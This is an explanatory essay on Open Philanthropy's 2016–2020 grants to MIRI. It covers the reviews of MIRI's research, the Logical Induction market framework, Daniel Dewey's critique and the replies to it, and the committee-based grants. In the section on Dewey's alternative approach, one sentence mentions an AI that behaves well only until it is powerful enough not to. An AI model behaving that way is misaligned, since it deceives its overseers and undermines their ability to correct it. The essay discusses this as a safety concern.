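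In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (November 2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought that putting a vague problem into technical terms was important work, and that the solution was sometimes easy afterwards. This raises the question of whether the reviewers had considered the problems MIRI posed or only the solutions. He also found a supervisor's help a confusing standard, since it is much easier to progress quickly in an established field than to start one. He could believe that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but the wording seemed to him to imply a much lower level.

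Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, replied that he and several other reviewers cared a lot about theory-building. He quoted the external reviewer who had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and another who doubted that *Asymptotic Convergence* described its problem well. Both reviewers questioned MIRI's definitions, not just the difficulty of its proofs. Steinhardt added that a definition cannot be judged separately from what people can prove with it.

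Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviews had been at least significantly concerned with theory-building. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how to interpret MIRI's trouble explaining itself. He was inclined to assume there was something valuable behind the poor explanations, while Open Philanthropy suspected there might not be much there.

Steinhardt was right about the reviews, but Cotton-Barratt had a point about the summary sentence. It compares amounts of work, so anyone who read only that would not learn that the reviewers had also questioned whether MIRI was asking useful questions.

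### Eight reasons to give something

Open Philanthropy first considered how much money MIRI could use. MIRI expected to raise $1.6 to $2 million from other sources in 2016 and had $2.4 to $2.6 million in reserve. Soares said that with a budget of $3 to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would cover nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and other staff. MIRI would spend any additional money on prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and wanted to offer $5 million in prizes.

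A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of the gap. Open Philanthropy decided against it, mainly because of its reservations about Agent Foundations. Looking back in 2017, it also mentioned that it had found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate.

Open Philanthropy could also have given nothing. It had eight main reasons not to, and the reviews could affect only some of them:

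| Reason for giving | Open Philanthropy's explanation | Could the reviews affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment might be wrong | Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work | Yes |
| MIRI might improve | Most researchers were fairly new, and some had started on machine learning | Partly |
| More researchers and approaches | MIRI would bring in people who might not otherwise work on AI safety | Partly |
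| Early work on value alignment | MIRI had written about the problem in depth since 2001 | No |
| Help for other people and groups | MIRI had supported several that now did useful work | No |
| Shared values | MIRI was especially close to Open Philanthropy on effective altruism | No |
| Readiness | MIRI already worked on the right danger and could use more money | No |
| Time spent on the review | Senior staff had helped a great deal, and Open Philanthropy would ask for more | No |

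The last five reasons would have been equally strong if every reviewer had called every paper worthless.

Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about its own assessment was the reason for the grant most closely connected to the reviews. MIRI had worked on the technical side of AI risk for years while hardly anyone else did, so it might have understood something that the reviewers did not. If so, supporting it could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to do so. Open Philanthropy noticed that Paul Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. He had also worked on MIRI's research, which could have given him a better understanding of it or made him more sympathetic.

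In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the lack of expert support against the institute, but by 2016 his organisation was counting the lack of qualified experts partly in its favour. That follows from his change of mind about who the experts were, but it is a risky argument for a funder to use often, because plenty of obscure research is hard to judge and most of it is probably not very valuable. Open Philanthropy limited the risk by saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

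The hope that MIRI would improve depended on work that the reviews barely covered. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier results, but Open Philanthropy expected to remain quite uncertain about it until MIRI had written it up. Open Philanthropy also did not know what to expect from the machine learning agenda. It thought it might like that research better than Agent Foundations, but that MIRI might have less of an advantage over other researchers in that area.

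Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers who thought carefully about AI safety, and guessed that MIRI would generally not draw them away from leading AI laboratories, where it thought they could probably do more good. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were much more likely than other safety researchers did, and Open Philanthropy valued this pessimism because it wanted somebody to concentrate on how standard approaches might fail. These reasons did not depend on MIRI's papers being good. But new researchers have to produce something useful eventually, so doubts about MIRI's existing work also weaken the first reason a little.

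Open Philanthropy treated MIRI's early work on value alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want, mostly as a reason to reward MIRI for what it had already done. It thought MIRI had described this problem at greater length than people who had been warning about advanced AI for longer. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money in recognition. Open Philanthropy also took MIRI's record as evidence of what it might do in the future. MIRI had given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers, both of which Open Philanthropy now funded, and it might do similar good again in ways that nobody could predict.

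The payment for time followed GiveWell's custom of giving "participation grants" to charities that went through its reviews. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had put several times as much effort into the process as such charities usually did, but said that this would not justify the whole $500,000. The custom is sensible, because a small organisation that gives up weeks of its senior staff's time should not end up worse off for being open. It also means that some of the money was for taking part in the review, whatever the reviewers concluded about MIRI's work.

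### The reservations

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about MIRI's core activity, research. It had put a great deal of effort into understanding the case for that research and remained unconvinced of its value.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways. It believed this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It said unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff had created similar risks, but gave no examples, so readers cannot tell how serious this was. The criticism partly offsets the credit for describing the problem early. If Open Philanthropy was right on both points, MIRI had made value alignment better known but had also discouraged some of the people best placed to work on it.

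Finally, MIRI had little to do with mainstream academia and very little practical experience of machine learning. Jessica Taylor, a recent hire, was the only exception Open Philanthropy named. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research would work best when closely tied to the most advanced machine learning, though it admitted that nobody yet knew what safety work the leading laboratories would produce. MIRI's distance from the field was a weakness in its research, but it also helped make MIRI's approach different enough to be worth supporting.

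### Choosing the sum and the conditions

Open Philanthropy had difficulty choosing the size of the grant, and felt that one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000 to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all of MIRI's needs. The grant would increase MIRI's expected income for the year by 25% to 31%.

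Open Philanthropy compared the amount with what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest. It added that it considered MIRI's research less valuable than theirs, but that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference. A donor who saw only the two sums could easily have concluded that Open Philanthropy valued both groups' research equally. Good Ventures at least included the "strong reservations" in its short public record of the grant.

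The grant was for one year, with a strong chance of renewal the next. Open Philanthropy thought its questions about MIRI would take longer than a year to answer, and that regular support would help MIRI plan. After two years it would probably carry out a more thorough reassessment. To continue its support then, it would probably need to see at least one of three things:

- a stronger case for the relevance of the Agent Foundations research, in a form that was easier to evaluate;
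- impressive results from the machine learning agenda;
- some new benefit of another kind.

The first condition required MIRI to do the explaining, which was fair after many hours of unsuccessful conversation. The third was so broad that MIRI could have met it without publishing any more theorems.

### How MIRI responded

MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September. It was the largest grant MIRI had received and the second-largest contribution of any kind. Soares told supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and that the reviews were "generally negative". He considered the criticisms reasonable, meaning that he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve.

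His main answer was logical induction, which he said had come directly from the two papers on logical uncertainty. He said this made him more confident than the reviewers that those papers were steps in the right direction. If the reviewers couldn't see this, he wrote, perhaps MIRI had explained itself badly, or the results' importance was hard for anyone to judge from the papers alone. This was a better defence than the forecasts because other people would be able to check it once MIRI published the result, but until then most donors had to rely on his word.

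In October, MIRI staff answered questions from the public in *Ask MIRI Anything*. One person asked how someone with only college-level mathematics should evaluate MIRI's work. MIRI (2016) offered no simple test and suggested gathering many pieces of indirect evidence. Its own list was unusually frank for an organisation in the middle of a fundraiser. It included the external reviewer's praise for the theorem-proving paper, but also the reviewers' low opinion of the work that led to logical induction, the advisers' doubts about relevance, and the lack of public endorsements from leading decision theorists.

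Lewis doubted that experts in the field would need long conversations with MIRI to see the value of its work, and Dewey had already worked with MIRI and spent about 100 hours on its agenda. Lewis wrote that blaming the poor reviews on misunderstanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research.

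Soares admitted that the gap between his views and Dewey's had surprised him. He took much of the blame, saying he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the review. Dewey had asked him what specific failure an advanced AI would exhibit only if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, but later thought he should have said straight away that MIRI mostly did not choose its research to prevent specific failures. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and it was often quite different from what Soares thought he had explained.

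If that is accurate, Dewey had spent much less than 100 hours hearing a good explanation. His doubts were still stronger evidence than those of the external reviewers, because a sound argument should have had the best chance of convincing a reader like him. Soares said that the field had no textbooks or courses, and he expected such conversations to become easier as MIRI learned to explain its reasoning. He accepted that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer results.

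Lewis and Carl Shulman bet $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable.

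## 2017: one favourable review and a grant of $3.75 million

In September 2016, a month after Open Philanthropy awarded it $500,000, MIRI published the result it had previously presented only in person. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, describes a way to assign a probability to every mathematical statement and improve those probabilities over time. The paper soon attracted some notice outside MIRI's circle. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a "major 130-page paper" on a question that kept coming up in his comments section.

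### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors imagined a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a 50% chance of being true sets the price at 50 cents and must trade shares at that price with anyone who asks, so it loses money if its probabilities are bad.

Philosophers had long defended the rules of probability in a similar way. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks the rules a "Dutch book", a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem you don't can also take your money, so only someone who knows every theorem is safe. MIRI's researchers made the standard achievable by limiting what the bookmakers can do.

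Their market runs for an endless series of days and gradually receives theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might receive every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The traders are computer programs that place orders each day based on the prices so far. A trader counts as efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

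A trader's orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Suppose a statement is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders make money by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and by selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at any price. If it has to change its order gradually, there must be some price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can choose that price.

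Judging whether a trader is winning is harder, because it may hold shares in statements that nobody has settled. The paper values the trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true or false to the statements that the theorems released so far have not ruled out. Only the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" is used to rule assignments out. A trader *exploits* the market if its worth, across all days and the assignments still possible on each, never falls below some fixed minimum but has no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a "logical inductor".

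### A trader in the digits of pi

Suppose that the market always charges 30 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7", whichever digit is on offer. A trader sells one share, waits until the digit is known, and then sells a share in the next. These are its results if it starts at the first decimal place:

| Digits settled | Received | Paid out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $3.60 | $0 | $3.60 |
| 13 | $3.90 | $1 | $2.90 |
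| 100 | $30 | $8 | $22 |
| 1,000,000 | $300,000 | $99,800 | $200,200 |

The trader never risks more than 70 cents, because its worst position comes just after its first sale, when it has 30 cents and might owe $1. If 7s keep turning up about one time in ten, its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. To obey the rule about smoothness, it could sell nothing at 10 cents, a full share at 20 cents, and part of a share in between. At a price of 5 cents, another trader could make money by buying.

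The trader has to wait for each result. If it sold shares in 1,000 unsettled digits at once, it would receive $300, but it would owe $1,000 if all of them were 7s, which the known theorems would not yet rule out. If it kept adding to these sales, its possible losses would grow without limit.

The first million digits are easy to calculate, so a sensible market would base its prices on the calculated values. The more interesting case is digits so remote that the market has to set each price long before anyone can know the answer, and the same argument applies to them. If the price stayed at 30 cents, or even at 11 cents, some patient trader could make an unlimited profit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits.

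### What follows from one condition

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The researchers designed their method around only two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow from those two.

For instance, prices eventually settle. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also obey the ordinary rules of probability. A logical inductor has fairly accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones.

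The market can also price claims accurately before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general and each run takes far longer than the one before. The market will eventually learn to price "run *n* outputs 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day *n*, even if run *n* will not finish for centuries. "Logical Induction" compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

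The market also reconciles the aims of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, because the condition rules out both traders who profit from mistakes about logical relations and traders who profit from mistakes about patterns. If the prices of the ten possible values of a digit add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share in each and pay back exactly $1. If they add up to $1 but the 7 costs 91 cents, a different trader can sell the 7s and make about 81 cents a share on average.

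The paper also addresses the misleading batches of results that EvOp, the algorithm in *Asymptotic Convergence*, was designed to handle. It proves that a logical inductor's errors average out if it is judged only on predictions spaced widely enough for it to learn each result before making the next prediction. EvOp had relied on much the same spacing.

### What it costs to run

The proof that a logical inductor exists includes an algorithm. It goes through the efficient traders, adding one each day. It gives each trader several budgets, blocks any trade that might lose more than the budget, and merges all the orders into those of one large trader, with smaller stakes for traders added later. It then finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, with the limit halving each day after that, so the combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total.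 If any efficient trader could make an unlimited profit from a limited risk, the combined trader would make one too, because all the others together can lose only a limited amount.

The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list after another until a list works. With 20 statements and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10<sup>40</sup> lists to try, and both the number of statements and the precision of the prices have to grow. The guarantees are also weak. The prices will eventually reflect any pattern that can be computed efficiently, but nobody can say when. "Logical Induction" calls the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The method also does not choose which questions are worth thinking about.

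*Logical Induction* answers only some of the complaints about the earlier papers. One external reviewer had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones. In *Logical Induction*, a single condition with a clear motive leads to many properties people already wanted, which is a good sign that it is not arbitrary. Reviewers who had objected that no computer could use the earlier methods in practice had as much reason to object to this one.

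In July 2017, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. It covered the condition and its main consequences. MIRI's most ambitious result had therefore passed ordinary peer review in some form before Open Philanthropy's next decision.

### Dewey's assessment

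Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it planned to write more about MIRI's research. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, did so on the Effective Altruism Forum in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017), which gave his own opinion and not his employer's. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of his draft, and with each other. He decided to publish an imperfect version instead of revising it indefinitely, and warned that some of it was very likely mistaken, though he did not know which parts.

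He understood highly reliable agent design as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed arguments for it, but none of these seemed to capture what MIRI thought, so he used a simpler one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
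2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to leave the AI with disastrously wrong goals.
4. The designers should therefore start by working out such an account.

This argument does not depend on any particular way an AI might fail. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, which has often produced discoveries that nobody could have planned, such as those of Maxwell, Einstein and Turing.

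He agreed that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of its reasoning that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide such a description.

Dewey's main reason was that he could not find any case in which a complete theory of this sort had helped anyone design, explain or repair a real AI system. AIXI, the model of an ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2012, was the obvious candidate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that it inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. A real system could only approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The theory might also divide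 up the problem differently from the way the machine did. He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%.

Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the research. He considered several innocent explanations, including that researchers might not have understood MIRI's work because it came from outside academia and was written in an unfamiliar style. But the external reviewers in 2016 had generally described the papers accurately, and some had admired the one on theorem proving, which suggests they were not dismissing MIRI as an outsider. Dewey gave most weight to the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who understood the danger from AI and had discussed the research with him at length. Other topics that MIRI had promoted were attracting more interest. Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work,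 and researchers at his Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were writing papers on it.

Dewey offered a good counterexample to his own argument, a case in which good work from MIRI had apparently gone unappreciated. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so, yet few professional philosophers supported it. He did not think the same had happened in AI, because he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied the research closely and been impressed by it.

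Because of these doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research, if it matured and few people worked on anything else, would significantly help to make the first advanced AI safe.

### The alternative

Many people were working on other things, though, and Dewey thought one of their approaches was more promising. He called it "learning to reason from humans" and based his account of it largely on Paul Christiano's writing.

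Most AI systems learn to produce good results and work out their own ways of getting them. Under this approach, researchers would train a system on the reasoning itself, so that each step matched what a person had demonstrated or would approve of. A catastrophic decision could then arise only from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and to check with a human before doing anything drastic.

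The system would not need to understand people perfectly. Christiano pointed out that even a vague understanding of humans is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. A roughly correct system would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its understanding could improve from there. Christiano compared the target to a large crater, where landing anywhere inside is good enough.

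Dewey liked that this approach resembled existing AI research, because that meant it would probably apply to whatever people built first. If MIRI was right that designers needed a deeper theory, he expected some earlier and weaker system to fail in a way that showed the need for one. He admitted that some dangers would give no such warning, such as an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to.

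He was about 75% confident that such research was more promising than MIRI's. He gave three reasons for not being more confident: learned reasoning might be much harder to make safe in systems far more capable than people, parts of MIRI's research might turn out to be necessary for it, and hardly anyone had studied the question.

After allowing for other research, he lowered his 20% to about 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for funding. He did not show how he combined the numbers. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give 5%, so he presumably thought MIRI's theory was most likely to work in situations where the alternative would work poorly, or that the two might be useful together.

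Ten percent is a lot for a problem of this size, and Dewey was "excited to support at least some" of the research. MIRI could use more money, and other funders were unlikely to provide it. MIRI's staff had been thinking well about the danger for years, and he thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from drawing capable people into AI safety, and MIRI's theoretical work did that less well than other topics. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its approach had promise. He was therefore ambivalent about funding more of this research.

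### The replies

Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent but changed the third step. He worried about early design choices that look minor but later make a system very hard to align with what its operators want, and did not expect small mistakes to cause catastrophes directly. He compared these choices to one made by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That decision was still causing security holes decades later. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely get stuck, either because it could not build the AI or because it could see that the AI was unsafe but could not fix it in time.

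He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps. It mainly combined ideas that the field already used, so nobody should expect it to add much. Probability theory was a better example, because researchers use Bayes' theorem to understand and justify practical methods without building anything that follows it exactly. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

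Another reader, Kaj, gave an example from software. Programs that run several processes on the same data often go wrong because two processes change something at once, or because each waits forever for the other. Engineers developed temporal logic to state exactly what such a program must do, such as that a process requesting a resource will eventually get it. The logic does not describe the whole program, but it makes one difficult part of the design much easier to get right. This is a reasonable answer to Dewey's doubts about complete theories, because an incomplete one could still be valuable, but it does not supply the missing example of a theory like MIRI's helping with a real AI.

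Rice and Manheim later distinguished four arguments for this research: it might add some useful knowledge, make people less confused about what they are building, allow them to build one well-understood AI from the ground up, or let them predict the behaviour of any AI. They noted that supporters sometimes used several of these arguments or left it unclear which they meant. This may explain why Dewey found the research so hard to pin down. His objections count most against the last two arguments, which need a precise theory. Soares mostly defended the second, which is easier to believe but harder for a funder to check.

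Wei Dai objected to the comparison with Christiano's approach, which he thought might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He estimated that there was at least ten times as much online discussion of MIRI's approach, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on the alternative. Critics might each have noticed a different flaw in Christiano's approach and kept quiet, thinking that one flaw was not so bad.

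Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to criticize, since he was already writing code for it, while some of MIRI's ideas were too vague to criticize. He also thought MIRI would run into many of the same problems. A logical inductor, for example, may learn a rule that works well until circumstances change and then fails badly, as a neural network may. Dewey added that after all his conversations with MIRI, he still found Christiano's reasons easier to follow. Dai suspected that they were easy to follow because nobody had yet forced Christiano to add the complications. For example, Christiano would have to explain how a safe AI could keep up with a rival whose owner allows a powerful but dangerous technique that the safe AI's human overseer forbids.

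This exchange somewhat weakened the case for Dewey's 75%. He had compared an approach that critics had examined for years with one about as old as some of their objections. But he had already cited the lack of research on Christiano's approach as a reason for caution, and funders have to compare options at different stages.

Dai then pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted a similar group of likely critics about its grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI, where two of the advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the four, replied that he thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea even though he was critical of deep learning, but he agreed that the public explanation of the grant did not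 reflect well on Open Philanthropy. He could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. Dai responded by listing eight people who had taken part in MIRI's online research forum, three of whom had since joined its staff.

A reader named Eli questioned Dewey's conclusion about money. Dewey had said that MIRI was about the right size, and Eli suspected he would have said the same if it had been half or twice as big. Eli suggested ignoring MIRI's current staff numbers and asking how many people should work on something with a 10% chance of being crucial to humanity's survival. He answered that as many as were available should. Another commenter pointed out that Good Ventures had far more money than good AI safety projects to spend it on. Dewey's preference for projects that attract new researchers partly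 answers these objections, but he never explained why his 10% estimate justified MIRI's existing size and no more.

### The grant

Three months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years for general support. It listed Nick Beckstead as the investigator, as it had in 2016. MIRI planned to spend most of the money on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff.

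The grant paid $1.25 million a year. MIRI explained that this was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The full estimate, $2.5 million a year, was about one and a half times what MIRI had spent in 2015. MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation would stay independent and not collapse if one funder left. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and other donors matched it.

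| | Given in 2016 | Refused in 2016 | Given in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Years | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | $500,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,750,000 |

MIRI would receive two and a half times as much per year as before. This was a sixth less per year than the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected 14 months earlier, but a quarter more in total because the new grant lasted longer.

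The grant also came sooner than expected. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had planned to consider renewing its support after a year and to reassess it more thoroughly after two, around August 2018. Instead, about ten months before that date, it made a much larger commitment that ran to late 2020. It acknowledged the change in timing and gave two main reasons.

The more important one was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. It described the reviewer as "interested in AI safety", "rated as an outstanding researcher by at least one of our close advisors", and "generally regarded as outstanding by the ML community". It had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a similar degree and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

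Despite the favourable review, Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its technical advisers' opinions "still leaves us skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", taking into account how different it was from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy would not generally give another group so much because of one review, but it already had other reasons to support MIRI, such as its early work on the problem, its distinctive outlook and shared values.

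The other reason was that Open Philanthropy was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like too strong an endorsement, because it had recommended several more AI safety grants since 2016. This is sensible, but it means that part of the increase reflected a change in Open Philanthropy's other grants and had nothing to do with MIRI's research.

### How much one reviewer should count

Open Philanthropy could remain sceptical and still be moved by one opinion without contradicting itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that its advisers together would give MIRI's research a 3% chance of being extremely valuable, and the new reviewer would give it 50%. If Open Philanthropy thought there was a 10% chance that the reviewer was the better judge, its own estimate should be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50%, or 7.7%. It would still think the research probably wouldn't matter much, but its estimate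 would have more than doubled. One strong expert can make this difference because the claim is only that the research might be extremely valuable. One favourable review against several doubtful advisers would have been far too little to show that MIRI was probably right.

The criteria also suited the problem Open Philanthropy had. Until then, the people most excited by MIRI's mathematics mostly worked there or had come to the subject through its writing. An outstanding researcher with a reputation in mainstream machine learning was much less likely to admire the mathematics out of loyalty, or because they could not recognise weak work.

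The weakness is that a funder who keeps looking for a qualified enthusiast will eventually find one. Suppose that the research has a 10% chance of being extremely valuable, and that a well-qualified researcher would be very enthusiastic 20% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. These figures are invented too. What the funder should believe afterwards depends on how many people it asked:

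| What the funder knows | Chance that the research is extremely valuable |
|---|---|
| It asked one researcher, who was enthusiastic | 31% |
| It asked 20, and at least one was enthusiastic | 15% |
| It asked 20, and exactly one was enthusiastic | 2% |

In the last case, the one favourable review is evidence against the research, because about four of the 20 reviewers should have favoured it if it were valuable. A funder that reports the one favourable opinion but not how many people it asked leaves out the most important part of the evidence. Open Philanthropy said it "previously could find no one" like this reviewer, which suggests that it had been looking, but it did not say how many people it had approached.

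It would be unfair to count all the earlier reviews as failed attempts to get a favourable one, because the eight academics in 2016 had read other papers, and MIRI had always said that logical induction was better. An expert's admiration for a researcher's latest paper is new evidence, even to someone unimpressed by the earlier ones. But Christiano and Dewey had both reviewed logical induction in 2016, and in July 2017 Dewey still put the chance that this kind of research would help at only about 10%.

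Dewey's own figures suggest that one new advocate should not have changed much. He had lowered his figure from 25% to 20% mainly because few AI researchers were enthusiastic, then halved it to allow for other approaches. If the new review had removed this doubt completely, his final figure would have risen from 10% to about 12.5%. He had written that he did not know how many advocates it would take to change his mind, and that a lot would depend on who they were and why they were interested. A single advocate of the right kind might therefore have persuaded him more than this calculation suggests, but the announcement did not say whether that had happened.

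In 2016 Open Philanthropy doubted both the technical quality of MIRI's research and its relevance to making AI safe. An expert in machine learning who praises *Logical Induction* may mean that the mathematics is excellent, that it will help with safety, or both. If the review was mainly about quality, it addressed the doubt that Open Philanthropy had found hardest to settle for itself, but did little to resolve the more serious doubt about relevance. Open Philanthropy had also said what it would look for before continuing its support beyond two years. The closest item to this review was a stronger case that the research was relevant, which excellent mathematics does not make by itself.

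Outsiders cannot tell which kind of review it was. Open Philanthropy's announcement describes the reviewer but doesn't quote the reviewer's arguments or link to the review, and no public copy seems to have appeared since. For the 2016 grant, which was less than a seventh the size, Open Philanthropy had published nine of the 17 reviews with the names removed, so donors could read the objections and decide whether they agreed.

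## After 2017: what became of the grants and the research

In 2017 Open Philanthropy at least described the reviewer who had impressed it. Its next two grants to MIRI were together worth more than twice as much as the first two, but it explained each in a few sentences.

### Grants by committee

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $2,112,500 over two years, which MIRI announced as part of a new committee's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. In February 2020 it recommended $7,703,750 over another two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then.

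Open Philanthropy had found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in effective altruism. It explained in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it would no longer rely on a single program officer's recommendation. Instead, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations and how much, if any, to save. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

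Open Philanthropy set the grant by averaging the committee members' votes, rather than by majority decision, so that individual judgement would still count. If five members wanted to give MIRI nothing, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, the average would be $2 million, twice what the middle member wanted, because of the one $6 million vote. The grant would be the same if all five had voted for $2 million. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the amount whether most of the committee thought well of MIRI, and Open Philanthropy's description of the committee doesn't include the members' names or votes.

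Open Philanthropy wrote of the 2019 grant that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the committee had set the amount. It used almost the same sentence for the 2020 grant, and mentioned no new review of MIRI's research either time. In 2016 it had planned a more thorough reassessment after about two years and listed what it would probably need to see before continuing its support. It does not seem to have published that reassessment or said which of its conditions MIRI had met.

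It admitted, though, that it was overseeing and vetting these organisations less than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them.

MIRI calculated that the 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it usually avoided paying more than half. The share from Open Philanthropy's main funders was probably close to half, since $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders supplied that money.

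The 2020 grant seems to be Open Philanthropy's last for MIRI's own work. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records another $50,000 that November, but MIRI only passed it on to AI Impacts, a project on AI strategy. Two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams replaced the committee in February 2022. Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI seems to have publicly explained why the grants stopped.

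MIRI may not have needed more grants from Open Philanthropy. It announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it $15.6 million. It could spend up to $2.5 million of this a year until 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. The two gifts came to about $20 million, more than the total of Open Philanthropy's general-support grants to MIRI.

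### Research that outsiders could not see

By the time the committee first voted, MIRI had also given evaluators less to read. In November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit.

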